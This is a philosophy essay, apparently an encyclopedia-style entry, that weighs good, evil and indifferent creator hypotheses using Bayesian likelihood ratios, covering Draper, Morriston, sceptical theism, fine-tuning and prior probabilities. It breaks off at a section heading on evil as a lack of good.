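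Religious experiences can also be frightening. Lancaster-Thomas extends the evil-god challenge to these experiences, arguing, according to *Religious Disagreement, Religious Experience, and the Evil God Hypothesis*, that an evil God explains the negative ones as well as a good God explains the positive ones. If so, the balance of evidence depends partly on how common each kind is, and on how likely a good creator would be to cause negative experiences and an evil creator to cause positive ones. It also depends on how often a creator would mislead people, because a comforting vision is weak evidence of kindness if an evil creator would readily fake one.

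### Combining the arguments

Suppose one of these arguments has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a good creator over an evil one. Even odds between the two would become 3 to 1. The good creator would then have a probability of 0.75 if these were the only two possibilities, but 0.375 if there were a 0.5 probability that neither is true. A second argument with the same ratio could raise the odds to 9 to 1, and a third to 27 to 1.

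Several fairly strong arguments together can greatly raise the probability of theism. In a calculation Jäger bases on work by Winfried Löffler, theism starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. After three pieces of evidence, each roughly a hundred times as probable if theism is true as if it is false, its probability rises to 0.90. Löffler and Jäger use such results to question Swinburne's approach, because the results seem too good to be true.

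We can multiply the ratios this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, whether the creator is good or evil. Otherwise, we have to calculate the second ratio given the first piece of evidence.

Fine-tuning and consciousness are not independent evidence. Suppose that a good creator has a 0.9 probability of making conscious creatures with bodies and an evil one 0.3, and that either would fine-tune the universe if and only if it wanted to make them. Such creatures are then three times as likely under a good creator as under an evil one, and so is fine-tuning considered alone. But once we know that such creatures exist, fine-tuning is certain on both hypotheses, so it adds no support for either. Together, the two arguments favor a good creator by 3 to 1 rather than 9 to 1.

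Reports of religious experience overlap as evidence in a similar way. Millican notes that Roman Catholics may have visions of the Virgin Mary but never of Mohammed, which suggests that what people see depends heavily on what they have learned to expect. A thousand Catholics who report such visions therefore don't provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the creator's character.

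## Does an indifferent creator fit the world better than a good or an evil one?

In Part XI of the *Dialogues*, Hume's Philo considers four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe: that they are perfectly good, that they are perfectly malicious, that they are opposed, some good and some malicious, or that they are neither good nor malicious. Philo thinks that a mixed world could never prove a purely good or purely malicious cause. He admits that a war between good and evil powers would explain the mixture better than a perfectly good creator, but he sees no sign of such a war in nature's regular laws. He concludes that the fourth hypothesis is by far the most probable, and that the source of all things "has no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold".

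Philo dismisses mixed motives too quickly. Regular laws count against two powers fighting for control, but a single creator could lay down regular laws while caring only a little about its creatures, or caring more about something else. Hume's characters also discuss a good creator with limited power, which might have wanted a better world than it could make.

It isn't clear that Hume believed in an indifferent creator. Elsewhere Philo says that creatures as ignorant as we are would be presumptuous to declare that the causes of misery could easily have been different. Morriston suggests that Hume thought indifference was the least unlikely of the four hypotheses but didn't endorse any of them.

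The world's mixture of good and evil can support indifference even though indifference doesn't lead us to expect that mixture in particular, because a vague hypothesis can do better than a definite one whose prediction fails. Suppose there are ten kinds of world, ranging from unbroken misery to unbroken happiness, and an indifferent creator is equally likely to make any of them. Each kind then has a probability of 0.1. A good creator might have a 0.9 probability of making one of the three happiest kinds, which leaves 0.1 for the other seven. If our kind of world accounts for 0.02 of that, it is five times as probable given an indifferent creator as given a good one.

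### Draper on the biology of pain

Draper developed Hume's suggestion into a more detailed argument in *Pain and Pleasure: An Evidential Problem for Theists* (1989). He compares theism with the Hypothesis of Indifference, which holds that the nature and condition of sentient beings on earth do not result from benevolent or malevolent actions by any nonhuman person. The hypothesis is true if there is no creator, or if a creator made us without caring what happened to us.

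Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, sets out Draper's argument and criticises each step. The argument starts from the fact that much pain and pleasure is biologically useful, meaning it helps an organism survive or reproduce, and not by accident. When you touch a hot stove, pain makes you pull your hand away. The pain of someone burning to death is not useful in this way, but it is the same kind of pain. The pain of terminal cancer results from a body that has stopped working properly. Draper thinks nearly all biologically useless pain and pleasure resembles one of these last two cases.

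He divides what we know about pain and pleasure, O, into three observations.

| Observation | What it covers | Why Draper thinks indifference predicts it better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O₁ | Useful pain and pleasure in moral agents | A good creator would have moral reasons for allowing pain, and these might not match its biological uses |
| O₂ | Useful pain and pleasure in other sentient beings, such as most animals | Pain might play a moral role in human lives, but it can't play that role in theirs |
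| O₃ | Useless pain and pleasure | A good creator would make its creatures happier, and would link pain more closely to goods such as justice and virtue |

By the rules of probability, for any hypothesis H,

P(O|H) = P(O₁|H) × P(O₂|H and O₁) × P(O₃|H and O₁ and O₂).

The likelihood ratio for all the evidence is therefore the product of three ratios, one each for O₁, O₂ and O₃. If these were 5, 1.5 and 4, the facts about pain and pleasure would be 30 times as probable given indifference as given theism. Draper gives no figures, but he holds that O₁ and O₃ are much more probable given indifference, and O₂ somewhat more probable. He uses the weighted average described earlier to argue that theodicies do not raise the probability of the evidence given theism by much.

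Howard-Snyder objects that indifference alone gives us no reason to expect pain to be useful. We expect it because hearts, livers and other parts of organisms are useful, and theists know that too. So Draper needs a reason to think that a good creator would make pain an exception. He argues that, for all we know, a good creator's purposes might be incompatible with pain and pleasure being useful. Howard-Snyder replies that some purposes are compatible with their usefulness. For example, a creator might give us pleasure simply because pleasure is good, and the pleasure of eating would still keep us alive.

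This shows that useful pleasure is consistent with theism, but the argument is about how probable it is if theism is true. Theism seems to give us some reason to expect pain to be different from what we observe. An all-powerful creator could make a child pull her hand out of a fire without making the burn hurt for weeks afterwards, and a good creator would presumably want to spare her that pain.

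The strength of this reason is harder to judge. Howard-Snyder thinks it would justify only a slight preference for indifference. If a class has 51 women and 49 men, and one of them, Pat, is coming to see you, Pat is more likely to be a woman, but that wouldn't justify telling anyone that a woman is coming. If each of Draper's three ratios were as small as 51 to 49, their product would be only about 1.13.

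Howard-Snyder also thinks that Draper's point about animals proves less than Draper needs. If some of a creator's reasons for allowing pain apply only to moral agents, we might expect animals to suffer somewhat less than we do, but not to be free of pain, because the creator could have other reasons that apply to them. Howard-Snyder also says that he can't tell how much useless pleasure his own cats experience, or how much a good creator would give them. This objection is fair for cats that seem to be doing well, but it is less convincing for a mouse that one of them has caught, because we can think a good creator would have wanted the mouse to suffer less without knowing exactly how much less.

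### What other people expect

Philosophers have begun to test whether other people share Draper's judgment. In *Experimental philosophy and the problem of evil*, Church, McAllister and Spiegel (2025) describe a study in which participants imagined travelling to two planets very similar to Earth. Planet X has an all-powerful, wholly good creator God who is involved in people's lives. On Planet Y, no supernatural being is responsible for the condition of the people. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each planet would have a distribution of pain and pleasure similar to Earth's.

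Planet X averaged 4.41 and Planet Y averaged 4.83. About 41 per cent of participants scored Planet Y higher, including 28 per cent who scored it at least two points higher. The researchers had expected less agreement with Draper.

However, the other 59 per cent gave the good creator's planet an equal or higher score. The averages differ by less than half a point, and we can't work out the size of the likelihood ratio from a difference in confidence ratings. The sample also contained too many atheists and agnostics, who were much more likely to agree with Draper. Theists may have been confident about Planet X because they already believe that a good God made Earth. Church and colleagues plan to ask what someone with limited information should expect, which may reduce this problem. Even a perfect version of the study would compare a good creator with the absence of any supernatural influence,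 so it would not measure what people expect from an indifferent creator.

People respond differently when the question is about a single case. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and dies after several days of agony. He argued that it is reasonable to believe no greater good required its suffering. McAllister, Church and colleagues, in *Empirical Challenges to the Evidential Problem of Evil*, found that only 12.6 per cent of participants agreed with him to any degree. Reading about how fires benefit forests made the suffering seem much less pointless, but replacing the fawn with a boar or a vulture made no measurable difference. The 12.6 per cent figure may be too low, because the questions asked whether some greater good *could* come of the fire or some evil *could* have been prevented, and someone might agree that this is possible but still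 think it very unlikely.

Draper's argument is compatible with every evil having a purpose, because you can believe that and still be surprised, given a good creator, that so many purposes require so much pain.

### Two ways to defeat theism

In *Atheism and the Problem of Evil*, Draper (2025) defends two arguments against the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and loving agent created the cosmos. The first compares this view with a form of deism, which he says is no less plausible to begin with and fits the evidence much better. The second compares it with a naturalistic hypothesis he calls "anaxiarchism", which he says is much more plausible to begin with and fits the evidence at least as well.

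By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a rival can end up more probable than theism either by starting with a higher prior or by making the evidence more probable. If it has a 20-fold advantage in one and equals theism in the other, it ends up 20 times as probable as theism. A theist therefore has to answer both arguments, and a good answer to one may not help with the other. For example, a theodicy might improve theism's fit with the evidence, but it wouldn't raise theism's prior.

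Morriston's argument has the same form as Draper's comparison with deism, but Morriston sets a lower standard for success. Let H₁ be theism, H₂ the hypothesis of an indifferent creator, O the mixture of good and evil we observe, and B everything else we know.

1. O is significantly more probable given H₂ and B than given H₁ and B.
2. H₂ is no less probable than H₁ given B alone.
3. If both of these claims hold, it is unreasonable to accept H₁ once we know O.
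4. So it is unreasonable to accept H₁ once we know O.

Morriston uses "accept" to mean judging that a hypothesis is true or especially likely. If the mixture is r times as probable given indifference as given theism, and indifference starts out at least as probable as theism, then theism's probability is at most 1/(1 + r). This bound is 0.4 when r is 1.5 and about 0.09 when r is 10. The argument also works against an evil creator, who would have strong reasons to make us more miserable than we are.

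The argument does not show that the creator is indifferent. Suppose that good, indifferent and mixed creators are the only possibilities and start out equally probable. Suppose also that the world's mixture of good and evil is ten times as probable given an indifferent creator as it is given a good one, and twenty times as probable given a mixed creator as it is given a good one. The good creator then has a probability of 0.03, the indifferent one 0.32 and the mixed one 0.65. In this example, an indifferent creator is more probable than a good one but still probably doesn't exist. Morriston notes that he has also left out creators with limited power or knowledge, impersonal causes, and the possibility that nothing caused the universe.

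Theists have the most room to dispute premise 2. Morriston doesn't claim that theism and indifference are equally probable given all the evidence and arguments, and he allows that someone might have good grounds for theism apart from the mixture. That person would be like his second visitor, who knew in advance that the creator was good.

### When fine-tuning supports two creators

A theist might cite fine-tuning as such grounds. Several philosophers have noticed that fine-tuning can easily outweigh suffering as evidence if the only alternative to theism is that there is no creator. Others reply that this advantage disappears once we also consider an indifferent creator. The following illustration uses Barnes's figure of 1 in 10¹³⁶ for the probability of a life-permitting universe if there is no creator.

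| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a life-permitting universe | Probability of our mixture, given such a universe | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good creator | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Indifferent creator | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| No creator | 0.8 | 10⁻¹³⁶ | 0.9 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ |

If we ignore the indifferent creator, the odds favor theism by more than 10¹³² to 1. Suffering is strong evidence against theism, by a factor of 90, but that factor is tiny compared with Barnes's figure. If we include the indifferent creator, theism's probability is only 0.011, because fine-tuning supports both creators equally in this example and so doesn't offset the factor of 90.

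Other evidence for a creator has the same limitation. Even a well-attested miracle would support a good creator over an indifferent one only if the good creator were more likely to perform it. It may not be, since an indifferent creator that liked strange stories might perform miracles too.

Theism's advantage over the hypothesis of no creator also depends on accepting something like Barnes's figure. Someone might instead think that, without a creator, there is a one in a hundred chance that enough universes exist, with varied enough physical constants, for some to permit life. Replacing 10⁻¹³⁶ in the table with 0.01 would give the no-creator hypothesis a product of 0.0072, making it 72 times as probable as a good creator.

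### Would an indifferent creator make anyone?

The table assumes that an indifferent creator is as likely as a good one to make a universe that permits life. This is easy to question, because a loving creator has a reason to make someone to love. A creator with no interest in anyone's welfare needs some other reason, and might prefer an empty universe or none at all.

Morriston avoids this problem by telling all three visitors that the creator has a taste for beauty and a great variety of living things. Since they also know in advance that the world contains sentient creatures, his argument concerns only how well the creatures would fare, not whether an indifferent creator would have made any. Draper's aesthetic deism also gives the creator a motive, an interest in a good story.

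Adding these motives to the hypothesis makes it less probable. Suppose we leave the indifferent creator's motives unspecified, and only one such creator in a hundred would be interested in living things. If an interested creator has a 0.1 probability of making a life-permitting universe and the others have none, the overall probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The indifferent creator's product in the table is then 0.00009, slightly below theism's 0.0001. If one in ten were interested, its product would be 0.0009, still nine times theism's.

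We can easily imagine a creator who is interested in life but not concerned about individuals. People keep ant farms without worrying about each ant, and novelists give their favourite characters terrible diseases. However, the only minds we have studied belong to animals that evolved on one planet, and they may be a poor guide to the tastes of creators. An indifferent creator might also make an enormous number of universes without caring what was in them, so that some permitted life by chance. Our existence would then be unsurprising on Hartle and Srednicki's view that our evidence is only that somebody observes a life-permitting universe.

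The figure of 0.9 for our mixture may also be too high. A creator that wanted a good story could have chosen a far more dramatic one. Much of human history consists of people hoeing fields, and a great many animals have died unobserved soon after birth. If the probability of our mixture given an indifferent creator were 0.1, the odds would still be 10 to 1 for an indifferent creator over theism, given the other figures in the table. If we also assumed that only one indifferent creator in ten was interested in life, the odds would be even.

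Theism can therefore still be more probable than an indifferent creator, but theists need a reason to think that such a creator is much less probable than theirs to begin with, much less likely to make life, or a worse explanation of some of the other evidence.

### What theists can say

A theodicy could raise the probability of the mixture given a good creator, say from 0.01 to 0.5. The good creator's product in the table would then be 0.005, against 0.009 for the indifferent one, and theism's probability would be about 0.36. If people's moral knowledge and their experiences of a loving presence were together three times as probable given a good creator as given an indifferent one, the odds would become 5 to 3 in theism's favour. A defender of indifference could add that the creator finds religion entertaining, but this addition would lower the hypothesis's prior probability.

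Combining a theodicy with other evidence in this way is more promising than relying on fine-tuning, but the theodicy has to raise the probability of the mixture a great deal, by a factor of fifty in this example.

Another reply is that an all-knowing being could not be indifferent. Morriston sketches a similar argument against an evil creator. If everyone ought to promote the welfare of others, an all-knowing being would know this. If knowing what one ought to do always gives one at least some inclination to do it, that being would have some inclination to promote others' welfare, so it could not be perfectly malicious. Morriston notes that the argument might also rule out an indifferent creator.

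How much this helps depends on how confident we can be in the argument. Let q be the probability that it is sound. Suppose that if it is sound, a good creator gets all the prior probability shared between the good and indifferent creators, and that if it is unsound, the two are equally probable. The prior odds in favour of the good creator are then (1 + q)/(1 − q). If q is 0.5, the odds are 3 to 1. To offset the factor of 90 in the table, q would have to be about 0.98. Few arguments about the nature of morality deserve that much confidence, and this one depends on two claims, that we ought to promote each other's welfare and that knowing this would motivate any possible mind.

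Some theists instead question what perfect goodness involves. Church and colleagues describe Mark Murphy's view that God has reasons to promote our well-being but that these reasons don't require God to do so. If Murphy is right, a good creator might be much more likely to allow our mixture of good and evil than critics assume. Spiegel, in *The Evidential Problem of Evil and the Aesthetics of Surprise*, suggests that the amount of evil is a surprising feature of a divine drama and prepares for an even more surprising change for the better. But evidence that is surprising given a hypothesis still counts against it if a rival predicts the evidence better, so Spiegel's suggestion helps the probability of a good creator only if such a creator would be likely to write this kind of drama.

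On both views, a good creator would also behave more like an indifferent one. If it can be perfectly good without promoting our welfare, or if it lets us suffer partly for the sake of the plot, then the suffering we see is weaker evidence against its existence. But we also have less reason to expect that it would make creatures to love them, comfort them with religious experiences, or give them a happy life after death.

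## Can we judge what a creator would do if its reasons may be beyond us?

Draper and Morriston assume we can say roughly what sort of world a good creator would make. Many theists doubt this. An all-knowing creator would understand far more than we do about what is valuable and which goods depend on which evils, so it could easily have reasons that no human would think of. Stephen Wykstra defended this idea in 1984, and Draper later named it sceptical theism. Sceptical theists doubt our insight into a creator's reasons, but they can still firmly believe that the creator exists.

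Wykstra was replying to Rowe, who could find no good that would justify suffering like the burned fawn's and concluded that there probably was none. Wykstra called this a "noseeum" inference, after the reasoning "we don't see 'em, so they ain't there". Such inferences are sometimes good. Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Hud Hudson. If you search a small, open garden for a rabbit and don't find one, there probably isn't one. If the garden is enormous, you can't get into parts of it and your eyesight is poor, not finding a rabbit is very little evidence that there isn't one.

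How strongly our failure to find a justifying reason suggests that there is none depends on how likely we would be to miss one. If there is no such reason, we are certain not to find one. If there is one but we would miss it 95 per cent of the time, our failure to find it is only about 1.05 times (1/0.95) as probable without a reason as with one. If we would miss it only 5 per cent of the time, our failure is 20 times as probable without a reason. Wykstra thinks that if God exists, we should expect to miss many of God's reasons, so our failure to see them is weak evidence that there are none.

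Michael Bergmann, another sceptical theist, argues that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of, and the connections between them, are representative of all there are. Hendricks compares us to the owner of a 500-acre strawberry field who checks five acres and finds no rotten fruit, but can't conclude that the whole field is free of rot. If the five acres were chosen at random, they would at least show that rot was rare. But the field isn't free of rot if it contains a single rotten strawberry, just as a single adequate reason would justify the creator.

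This is a good reply to Rowe, but Morriston points out that it seems irrelevant to arguments like his own and Draper's. He and Draper argue that the world's mixture of good and evil is more surprising given theism than given indifference. They don't infer from our failure to find a justifying reason that there is none.

Bergmann and Peter van Inwagen therefore make a stronger claim, that the likelihood of the world's evils given theism is inscrutable. Climenhaga explains this to mean that we can't narrow the likelihood down at all between 0 and 1, so we can't say whether it is higher or lower than the likelihood given indifference. Even this would show only that we can't tell whether suffering is evidence against theism, not that it isn't. Wykstra originally claimed that suffering is not even weak evidence against theism, but later called that claim reckless.

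### Losing the problem of good

Hendricks uses sceptical theism to answer Law's evil-god challenge. For the sake of argument, Hendricks accepts that if belief in an evil creator is unreasonable, so is belief in a good one. But Law argues that belief in an evil creator is unreasonable because some of the world's goods seem to serve no evil purpose. If an evil creator's reasons could be as far beyond us as a good one's, our failure to see such a purpose is weak evidence that there is none. Law's argument against belief in a good creator therefore loses its support for the premise that belief in an evil one is unreasonable.

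Law might say he can just see that no evil purpose would justify so much good. Hendricks answers that theists could then say they can just see that a good purpose justifies the evil.

Theists who give this reply can no longer cite love, laughter and sunsets as evidence against an evil creator. Some may not mind, since few of the theist philosophers in Page and Baker-Hytch's survey rejected an evil creator mainly for that reason. But a thorough sceptic about creators' reasons must also give up Page and Baker-Hytch's own arguments that an evil creator would prefer torture-world and that a good one would be keener to make conscious creatures, because both require us to judge what a creator would do.

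Hendricks accepts that theists may still want to explain why they believe in a good creator and not an evil one. Hendricks suggests that they might be convinced by an ontological argument or by the historical evidence for the resurrection of Jesus, or that it might simply seem to them that a good God exists. Scepticism about the creator's reasons affects the ontological argument least, since it doesn't require predicting what the creator would do. The resurrection would favour a good creator only if an evil one were less likely to stage it, and a thorough sceptic can't say whether that is so.

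In *The proper basicality of belief in God and the evil-god challenge*, Hendricks (2022) argues that a good creator would probably give us a reliable way of knowing that it exists, whereas an evil one would have a reason not to, because unjustified beliefs are worse than justified ones. A defender of the evil creator might reply that such a creator could have an unknown reason to give us justified beliefs about it. Hendricks answers that people who can't tell whether their belief in an evil creator is justified should suspend it. But if a good creator's reasons are just as inscrutable, theists can't say that it would probably want us to know about it, so they should suspend their belief too. The argument therefore works only if our scepticism about a creator's reasons is mild enough to allow some predictions about what a good creator would do.

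### The sceptical demonist

Morriston invents a "skeptical demonist", who believes in an evil creator, the Demon, and defends this belief as sceptical theists defend belief in God. For all we know, she says, one of the reversed theodicies explains why the Demon permits so much good. If they all seem too far-fetched, she can say that we shouldn't expect to understand the Demon's reasons. She concludes that we can't judge how likely so much good would be if the Demon existed, so good things such as sunsets give us no reason to doubt its existence.

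Morriston thinks this defence fails. By hypothesis, the Demon hates our happiness and delights in our misery, which gives us a strong reason to expect a nastier world than ours. Some unknown consideration might make our world less surprising if we knew about it, but it is equally possible that one would make it more surprising. Morriston holds that these possibilities cancel out, so the original reason is as strong as before. The same argument applies to theism, except that a good God's preferences give us reason to expect a better world than ours.

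Morriston also rejects the demand that we first show that the Demon probably has no adequate reason for permitting so much good. He thinks this gets the order of reasoning backwards. We start with an expectation about how the Demon would behave, and conclude from it that the Demon is unlikely to have an adequate reason for making a world as pleasant as ours. These probabilities measure what a reasonable person should expect given her evidence, so we don't need to survey every possible good and evil to judge them.

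Sceptical theists answer that the known preferences are only part of what would move an all-knowing creator, and that we have no idea how large a part. Anyone who says the unknown considerations cancel out is assuming that they are about as likely to point one way as the other, and sceptical theists think we can't make that sort of judgment. Someone watching chess for the first time, knowing only the rules and that the grandmaster wants to win, might be surprised when she gives up her queen, but would be rash to bet much that she had blundered.

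But your surprise is still reasonable, and Morriston's argument requires only that. Wanting to win usually gives a player a reason to keep her queen. If someone told you that another player was trying to lose, the sacrifice would be some evidence that you were watching that player instead.

However, unknown reasons can matter even if they are equally likely to point either way. Suppose that, going by known preferences alone, a good creator has a 0.01 probability of making a world like ours (odds of 1 to 99), and that unknown reasons are equally likely to multiply or divide those odds by ten. The probability would then be about 0.092 or 0.001, which averages to about 0.046. This is more than four times the original probability, because the possible increase (0.082) is much larger than the possible decrease (0.009). If the probability of our world given indifference is 0.3, the evidence now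 favours indifference by about 6.5 to 1 instead of 30 to 1. Ignorance of a creator's reasons can therefore weaken the argument from evil considerably without making the likelihood inscrutable.

### What an unknown likelihood does to the odds

Suppose that theism and indifference are the only possibilities and start out equally probable, and that our mixture has a probability of 0.3 given indifference. The last column of the table adds evidence that is ten times as probable given theism as given indifference.

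| Likelihood given theism | Odds of theism to indifference | Probability of theism | Probability after the further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 30 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

If we know only that the likelihood given theism lies between 0.01 and 0.9, the odds could be anything from 30 to 1 against theism to 3 to 1 for it. Someone who started out exactly 50 per cent confident in theism can now say only that its probability is between 0.03 and 0.75. Some philosophers think a probability can itself be imprecise, spread over a range with no exact value for us to discover. They call this kind of widening "dilation", and on their view it affects theism just as much.

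Strong enough evidence can overcome a likelihood range with a lower limit of 0.01. Evidence a thousand times as probable given theism would raise the lowest possible odds to about 33 to 1 in favour of theism. But if the likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1, Climenhaga shows that no further evidence can raise the lower limit, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Simek (2025) agrees in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* that ruling out exactly zero hardly helps, since the likelihood could still be as close to zero as you like.

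Climenhaga concludes that people who consider the likelihood completely inscrutable should be agnostics. He imagines Andy, who decides whether to believe in God by tossing a coin. Even if Andy's evidence happens to make theism probable, his belief isn't rational, because he isn't responding to that fact. Climenhaga thinks that people who can't tell whether their evidence makes theism probable can't respond properly to that evidence either.

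A theist might say that we may believe something if, for all we know, it is highly probable. But atheists could use the same rule to reject theism. Climenhaga adds that the rule would also permit us to believe that a meteorite will wipe out most of humanity tomorrow. Such a strike would be another great evil, so we should also be unable to judge how likely it is given theism, and for all we know that likelihood is 1. The probability of the strike could then be at least as high as the highest probability theism could have.

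Could sceptical theists say that the likelihood is inscrutable for each individual evil, but not for all the evils together? Simek argues that this won't work, because the probability of the whole collection given theism is

P(E₁|T) × P(E₂|E₁ and T) × … × P(Eₙ|E₁ and … and Eₙ₋₁ and T).

If we know nothing about the probability of any individual evil, we need some other way to estimate the product of these probabilities. A theodicy that explained why a good creator would permit these kinds of evil could provide one, but it would require some of the insight into the creator's reasons that sceptical theists say we lack. Simek suggests that even if we can't say how likely an evil is to serve some greater good, we may still think a good creator would be unlikely to permit it.

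We can know the ratio of two likelihoods without knowing either one. Climenhaga may not know how likely he was to tie his left shoe first this morning, but he can see that theism makes no difference to that likelihood, so the ratio is 1. Sceptical theists can't assume that our world's mixture of good and evil is equally likely given a good creator and an evil one. If each likelihood could be anything from 0.01 to 0.9, their ratio could be anything from 1/90 to 90. Hendricks's reply to Law may stop us from calling the hypothesis of an evil creator unreasonable, but it doesn't show that the two creators are equally probable.

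### Whether fine-tuning survives

If we can't tell whether a good creator would permit a plague, it is hard to see how we could tell whether it would make a universe that permits life. Boyce (2026) takes this problem seriously in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*. The usual fine-tuning argument relies on the value of life, but for all a sceptical theist knows, creating life might prevent some greater good. Perhaps there is value in a perfect being existing alone, without very imperfect copies of itself.

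A moderate sceptical theist can still use the argument against the hypothesis that there is no creator. On Boyce's figures, the probability that one physical constant would permit life by chance is at most about 1 in 10⁶⁰. If the probability given a good creator is between 1 in 10¹⁰ and 1, the evidence favours a good creator over no creator by at least 10⁵⁰ to 1. As with Barnes's figure, a very rough idea of what a creator would do is enough for this comparison, but not for comparing a good creator with an evil or indifferent one.

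Boyce tries to defend the argument even to people who think the likelihood is completely inscrutable. He starts from known history, including the existence of life and reports of divine revelation, and treats the later discovery that life requires narrow conditions as the evidence. The discovery is very surprising if there is no creator, because the fact that life arose should have led us to expect that its requirements were easy to meet. It is much less surprising if an all-powerful creator intended there to be life, because narrow requirements would have been no obstacle.

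Boyce still needs some reason to think that a good creator, if there is one, might have intended life to exist. He finds it in reported revelations, many of which imply that God had this intention. He doesn't need the revelations to be probable, because even an atheist could accept that if a good creator existed, there would be a reasonable chance that one of the major religions was right about this intention.

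That seems plausible, but it isn't clear that a complete sceptic can accept it. The likelihood that a good creator would let all these religions be mistaken depends on its reasons, including any reasons for lying to us. Boyce suggests that we might have evidence that divine testimony is reliable, or might reasonably trust it, as we do other testimony, unless we have grounds for doubt. But if we may trust a reported revelation without first knowing what a good creator would do, we may also reasonably form some expectations about suffering from the claim that the creator is good.

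Boyce compares theism only with the hypothesis that there is no creator. An evil creator that wanted victims could have met the narrow requirements as easily as a good one.

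## Is a good creator more probable than its rivals before the evidence is weighed?

When the evidence favours neither of two hypotheses, the odds between them depend on their prior probabilities, and many theists think that a good creator has the higher prior. Some appeal to ontological arguments. Others argue that theism is an unusually simple hypothesis, that evil is only a lack of good and so couldn't be fundamental, or that a being who knew everything would be drawn to what is good. These arguments are mostly about an evil creator and are much weaker against an indifferent one.

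### Unlimited power and simplicity

Swinburne holds that a theory's intrinsic probability depends on how much it is meant to explain, how well it fits what we already know, and how simple it is. Theories of everything are all meant to explain the same thing, and there is no outside knowledge for them to fit, so he thinks only simplicity can make one intrinsically more probable than another. A simple theory posits few things, of few kinds, with few properties.

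On Swinburne's account, theism posits one thing with one basic property, which Poston describes as pure, limitless intentional power. You use intentional power when you raise your arm on purpose. A being with unlimited intentional power could do whatever it intended and would have the answer to any question it asked. Its power would be "pure" because no irrational desire or outside pressure would affect what it did. It would therefore know what was good and have no temptation to do otherwise, so theists wouldn't need to assume its goodness separately.

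Swinburne also thinks that zero and infinity are simpler than the numbers in between. If a particle had a mass of 0.34127 units, we would want to know why it had that mass, and we would have a similar question about a creator with a particular finite amount of power.

Miller uses a comparison with scientific laws to answer the objection that theism is less probable because it specifies unlimited power, which is only one of countless possible degrees of power. The law that all copper conducts electricity has endless rivals, such as the claim that all copper except one piece does, or all except two. If each rival were as probable as the law, the law would have almost no chance of being true, yet scientists reasonably believe such laws. The same preference for claims without exceptions would favour unlimited power.

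This gives us some reason to prefer an all-powerful creator to a limited one, but not a good creator to an evil one. "Perfectly evil" is as short a description as "perfectly good", and just as free of exceptions. John Collins therefore objects that Miller's argument shows at most that theism is simpler than belief in a creator who is merely very powerful and very knowledgeable. The argument may not count against an indifferent creator either, since such a creator has zero concern for our welfare, and Swinburne counts zero as simple. A mixed creator that cares about us to some particular middling degree is less simple.

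Álvarez (2025) reports in *El desafío del dios malvado* that Law has conceded that we can describe a good creator using only positive attributes, while an evil one combines power and knowledge with a negative attribute. Collins replies that all of an evil being's attributes are negative, because power and knowledge only make it worse, as Kant said coolness makes a villain worse. It is hard to see why any of this should affect the prior probabilities, since whether we approve of an attribute makes no difference to how much a hypothesis assumes.

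Simplicity favours a good creator over an evil one only if goodness follows from knowledge and freedom. Poston accepts that it follows only if moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. He argues that this requirement doesn't make theism more complicated, because the claim about motivation is necessarily true if it is true at all. But we can be unsure of a necessary truth, and someone who gives this one a probability of 0.5 should be at most 0.5 confident that goodness follows from knowledge and freedom.

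### Modest claims and unexplained limits

Draper replaces Swinburne's list with two criteria, which Miller calls modesty and coherence. A hypothesis is modest if it claims little, and coherent if its parts fit together well. Theism scores well on coherence because the creator's power, knowledge and goodness are all unlimited, but it isn't modest.

Draper compares source physicalism with its mirror image, source idealism, on which the mental world came first and produced the physical one. The two are equally specific and posit the same sorts of things, so he gives them the same intrinsic probability, which can be at most 0.5. Theism is only one version of source idealism. It adds that the creator is a single person who is eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. If source physicalism and source idealism each have a probability of 0.4, and theism gets a tenth of source idealism's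 share, then theism has a probability of 0.04, a tenth of source physicalism's.

Poston thinks theism should get much more than a tenth, because most other versions of source idealism include unexplained limits. If two finite minds made the universe, for example, nothing explains why there were two or why they had just that much power. Poston prefers this argument to the appeal to simplicity made by Swinburne, partly because Swinburne counts a theory as simpler if we can observe its properties more easily. Swinburne uses this rule to explain why we should expect emeralds to stay green rather than be "grue", meaning green if someone examines them before 2050 and otherwise blue. Poston objects that being easy to check doesn't make a theory more likely to be true, and that a mind with no shape, colour or location does badly by this standard anyway.

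If Poston is right and theism gets four fifths of source idealism's 0.4, its probability is 0.32, not far below source physicalism's. But his argument favours every unlimited creator, not only the good one. Draper's aesthetic deism, which differs from theism only in what the creator cares about, has no more unexplained limits than theism. If a good, an evil, an indifferent and a story-loving creator shared the 0.32 equally, each would have 0.08.

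Poston names three plausible theories of everything: theism, a form of atheism on which every possible universe exists, and axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because its existence is good, without anyone having made it. He doesn't insist on three. With ten plausible theories and equal priors, theism would still start at 0.1, and a modest amount of evidence could make a real difference.

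Poston leaves out an evil creator because he is inclined to think that evil is a corruption of good, which would make an evil creator limited. He also objects to Zoroastrianism because it involves a limited being. In it, a good creator opposes Angra Mainyu, an eternal spirit of destruction with great power but incomplete knowledge. Poston says that if we spread probability evenly over all the limits such a spirit might have, the probability that it exists is zero. But this shows only that each exact limit has a probability of zero, just as a dart that is certain to hit a board has a probability of zero of landing on any exact point.

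Law has a quicker way to lower the prior probability of both a good creator and an evil one. In a podcast that Álvarez describes, Law imagines coming into the kitchen in the morning and wondering whether tidy or untidy elves were there overnight. With no evidence for either, he reasonably concludes that there were no elves. But we know from long experience of kitchens that elves don't visit them. We have no similar experience of how universes begin, so Law needs something like Draper's argument to show that creators are improbable from the start.

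### Evil as a lack of good

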